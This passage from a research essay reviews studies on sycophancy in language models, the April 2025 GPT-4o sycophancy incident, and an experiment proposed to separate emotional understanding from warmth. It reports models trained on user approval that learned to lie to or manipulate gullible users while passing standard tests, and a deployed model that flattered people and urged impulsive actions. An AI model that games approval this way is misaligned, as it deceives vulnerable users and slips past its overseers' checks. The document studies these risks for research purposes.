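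Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then talked users out of their trips instead of lying to them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model's scores on these tests were no different from the original model's.

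This is an early result from small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

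Later work suggests that approval is only part of the reason models are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, including preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of reply raters prefer. In all nine comparisons, the models had reached at least 92% of their later level of sycophancy before that stage began. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

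One of the benchmarks measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. It counts emotional validation as sycophantic, which makes any warm model look worse. The three models averaged 47% on it before they learned to follow instructions and 78% afterwards. Developers choose the example replies used to teach instruction-following, so they bear much of the responsibility for the increase. These models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse replies and had no individual users to target, so the finding doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues.

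Zhu and colleagues trained their Qwen models on a similar reward, the mood and trust of a simulated user. Someone should test those models for targeted manipulation, since their higher scores can't rule it out.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the model three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

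User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. The small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It has since promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The case shows that the incentive Williams and colleagues simulated also exists in a real product. It is weaker evidence of cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish how much each contributed. Neither statement suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users or had become better at understanding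 emotions.

The users' reaction makes the trust route more plausible, and so does an experiment. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again. The researchers varied how much the model agreed with people, so the result doesn't show whether people would trust a warm model as much if it disagreed with them.

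### Can emotional skill protect people?

A model that reads distress accurately is more likely to refuse a request, challenge a belief or direct someone to help when it should. Suppose a man writes cheerfully that he has paid off his debts and found a new home for his dog. A model that detects only the cheerfulness will congratulate him, while a more perceptive one may ask whether he is thinking of ending his life. A helpful chatbot would also need to detect the same sign of dependence that Williams and colleagues' model exploited, so that it could encourage the person to see their friends.

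Shi and colleagues found some support for this. When they told GPT-4o-mini to put emotional connection first, its score for honesty under pressure rose from 12% to 51%, and its rate of safe responses rose from 77% to 88%. But telling it to put accuracy first raised the honesty score more, to 66%. The emotional instruction didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, whose honesty score fell from 50% to 48%.

They also added emotional remarks to the questions, as Ibrahim and colleagues had done. All six versions of the models they tested became more honest under pressure, by 5 to 24 points, and slightly less sycophantic. This conflicts with the earlier finding that a user's sadness made warm models less accurate, though the tests differ. However, the remarks made five of the six versions reason less accurately about medicine. Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered a medical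 question with details of crisis services.

The most encouraging training result comes from 4,803 examples that Shi and colleagues matched to the tasks they were testing. Training Llama on adaptive replies raised the share of questions on which it resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, while training it on warm replies to the same questions left the share at 3.7%. After the adaptive training, Llama still agreed with users about nine times in ten. About 15% of the examples taught it to correct people firmly, which probably helped more than any emotional skill. The rate of safe responses rose in Llama but fell in the other two models.

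There is less evidence about crises. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade replies to counselling questions, but a good grade doesn't show that a model would get someone in danger to accept help. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. That seems promising because it teaches a model what to do when kindness and accuracy conflict.

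### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers could start with one base model and train four versions for the same length of time. The first would learn to work out what people feel and why, from questions with carefully checked answers, but would keep a neutral style. The second would learn only a warm style, and the third would learn both. The fourth would train on neutral replies to unrelated questions, because retraining alone can change a model. Researchers would then use new emotional questions and ratings from people to check that each kind of training had changed what it was supposed to change and little else.

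The researchers would run the same propensity test on all four versions. To measure efficacy, they would randomly assign people to talk to one of the versions about a low-stakes decision, then record what each person chose and how much they trusted the model. They would then repeat the experiment with each version instructed to manipulate, to see whether the training had made the model better at it.

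Let U be 1 for the versions trained in understanding, W be 1 for those trained in warmth, and both be 0 otherwise. The share of people who end up choosing a bad option is then

share = a + bU + cW + dUW

Suppose the share is 30% with neither kind of training, 30% with understanding alone, 34% with warmth alone and 44% with both. Then b is 0, c is 4 points and d is 10 points. Training in understanding would do harm only in a model also trained in warmth, so an experiment on understanding alone would miss the harm.

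The experiment would be large but feasible. If about a third of people choose the bad option, detecting an average effect of 6 points with 80% probability takes about 1,900 people. Detecting an interaction (d) of the same size takes four times as many, about 7,700, which is fewer than Google DeepMind recruited. The researchers should also train each version several times, in case one run turns out unusually well or badly. They could then reward all four versions for approval and see which first learns to target gullible users.

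Existing studies each cover part of this design:

| Study | What the researchers varied | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm or cold style | Questions with known answers |
| Shi and colleagues | Tone, and in one case understanding and warmth together | Questions and graded replies |
| Williams and colleagues | Training on approval | Simulated users |
| Zhu and colleagues | Training on a user's mood and trust | Mostly simulated users |
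| The Stanford study | How far the model agreed with people | 2,405 people |
| Google DeepMind's study | Instructions to manipulate | 10,101 people |

None of them trained a model to understand emotions without also making it warmer or more pleasing. The nearest attempt is a small experiment in which Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen 2.5 7B for empathy. The model wrote an analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. A judge scored the accuracy of the analysis (x), the warmth of the reply (y) and how well the reply met the user's unspoken need (z), each on a scale that runs up to 1. The main part of the reward was the harmonic mean:

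3 / (1/x + 1/y + 1/z)

A reply rated .9 for warmth, .9 for meeting the need and .1 for understanding scores only about .25 overall, so the model couldn't score well by being warm without showing understanding.

After the training, the model's counselling replies improved from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while its general knowledge score fell from 35% to 29%. Its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%, but that is a difference of only seven or eight answers out of 125. The share of questions on which it resisted the user's opinion fell from 3.6% to 3.1%, or four or five answers out of 900. This was a single run with no neutral training for comparison, so it can't show whether rewarding understanding and warmth caused any of these changes. The reward also combined the two, so the run can't separate their effects.
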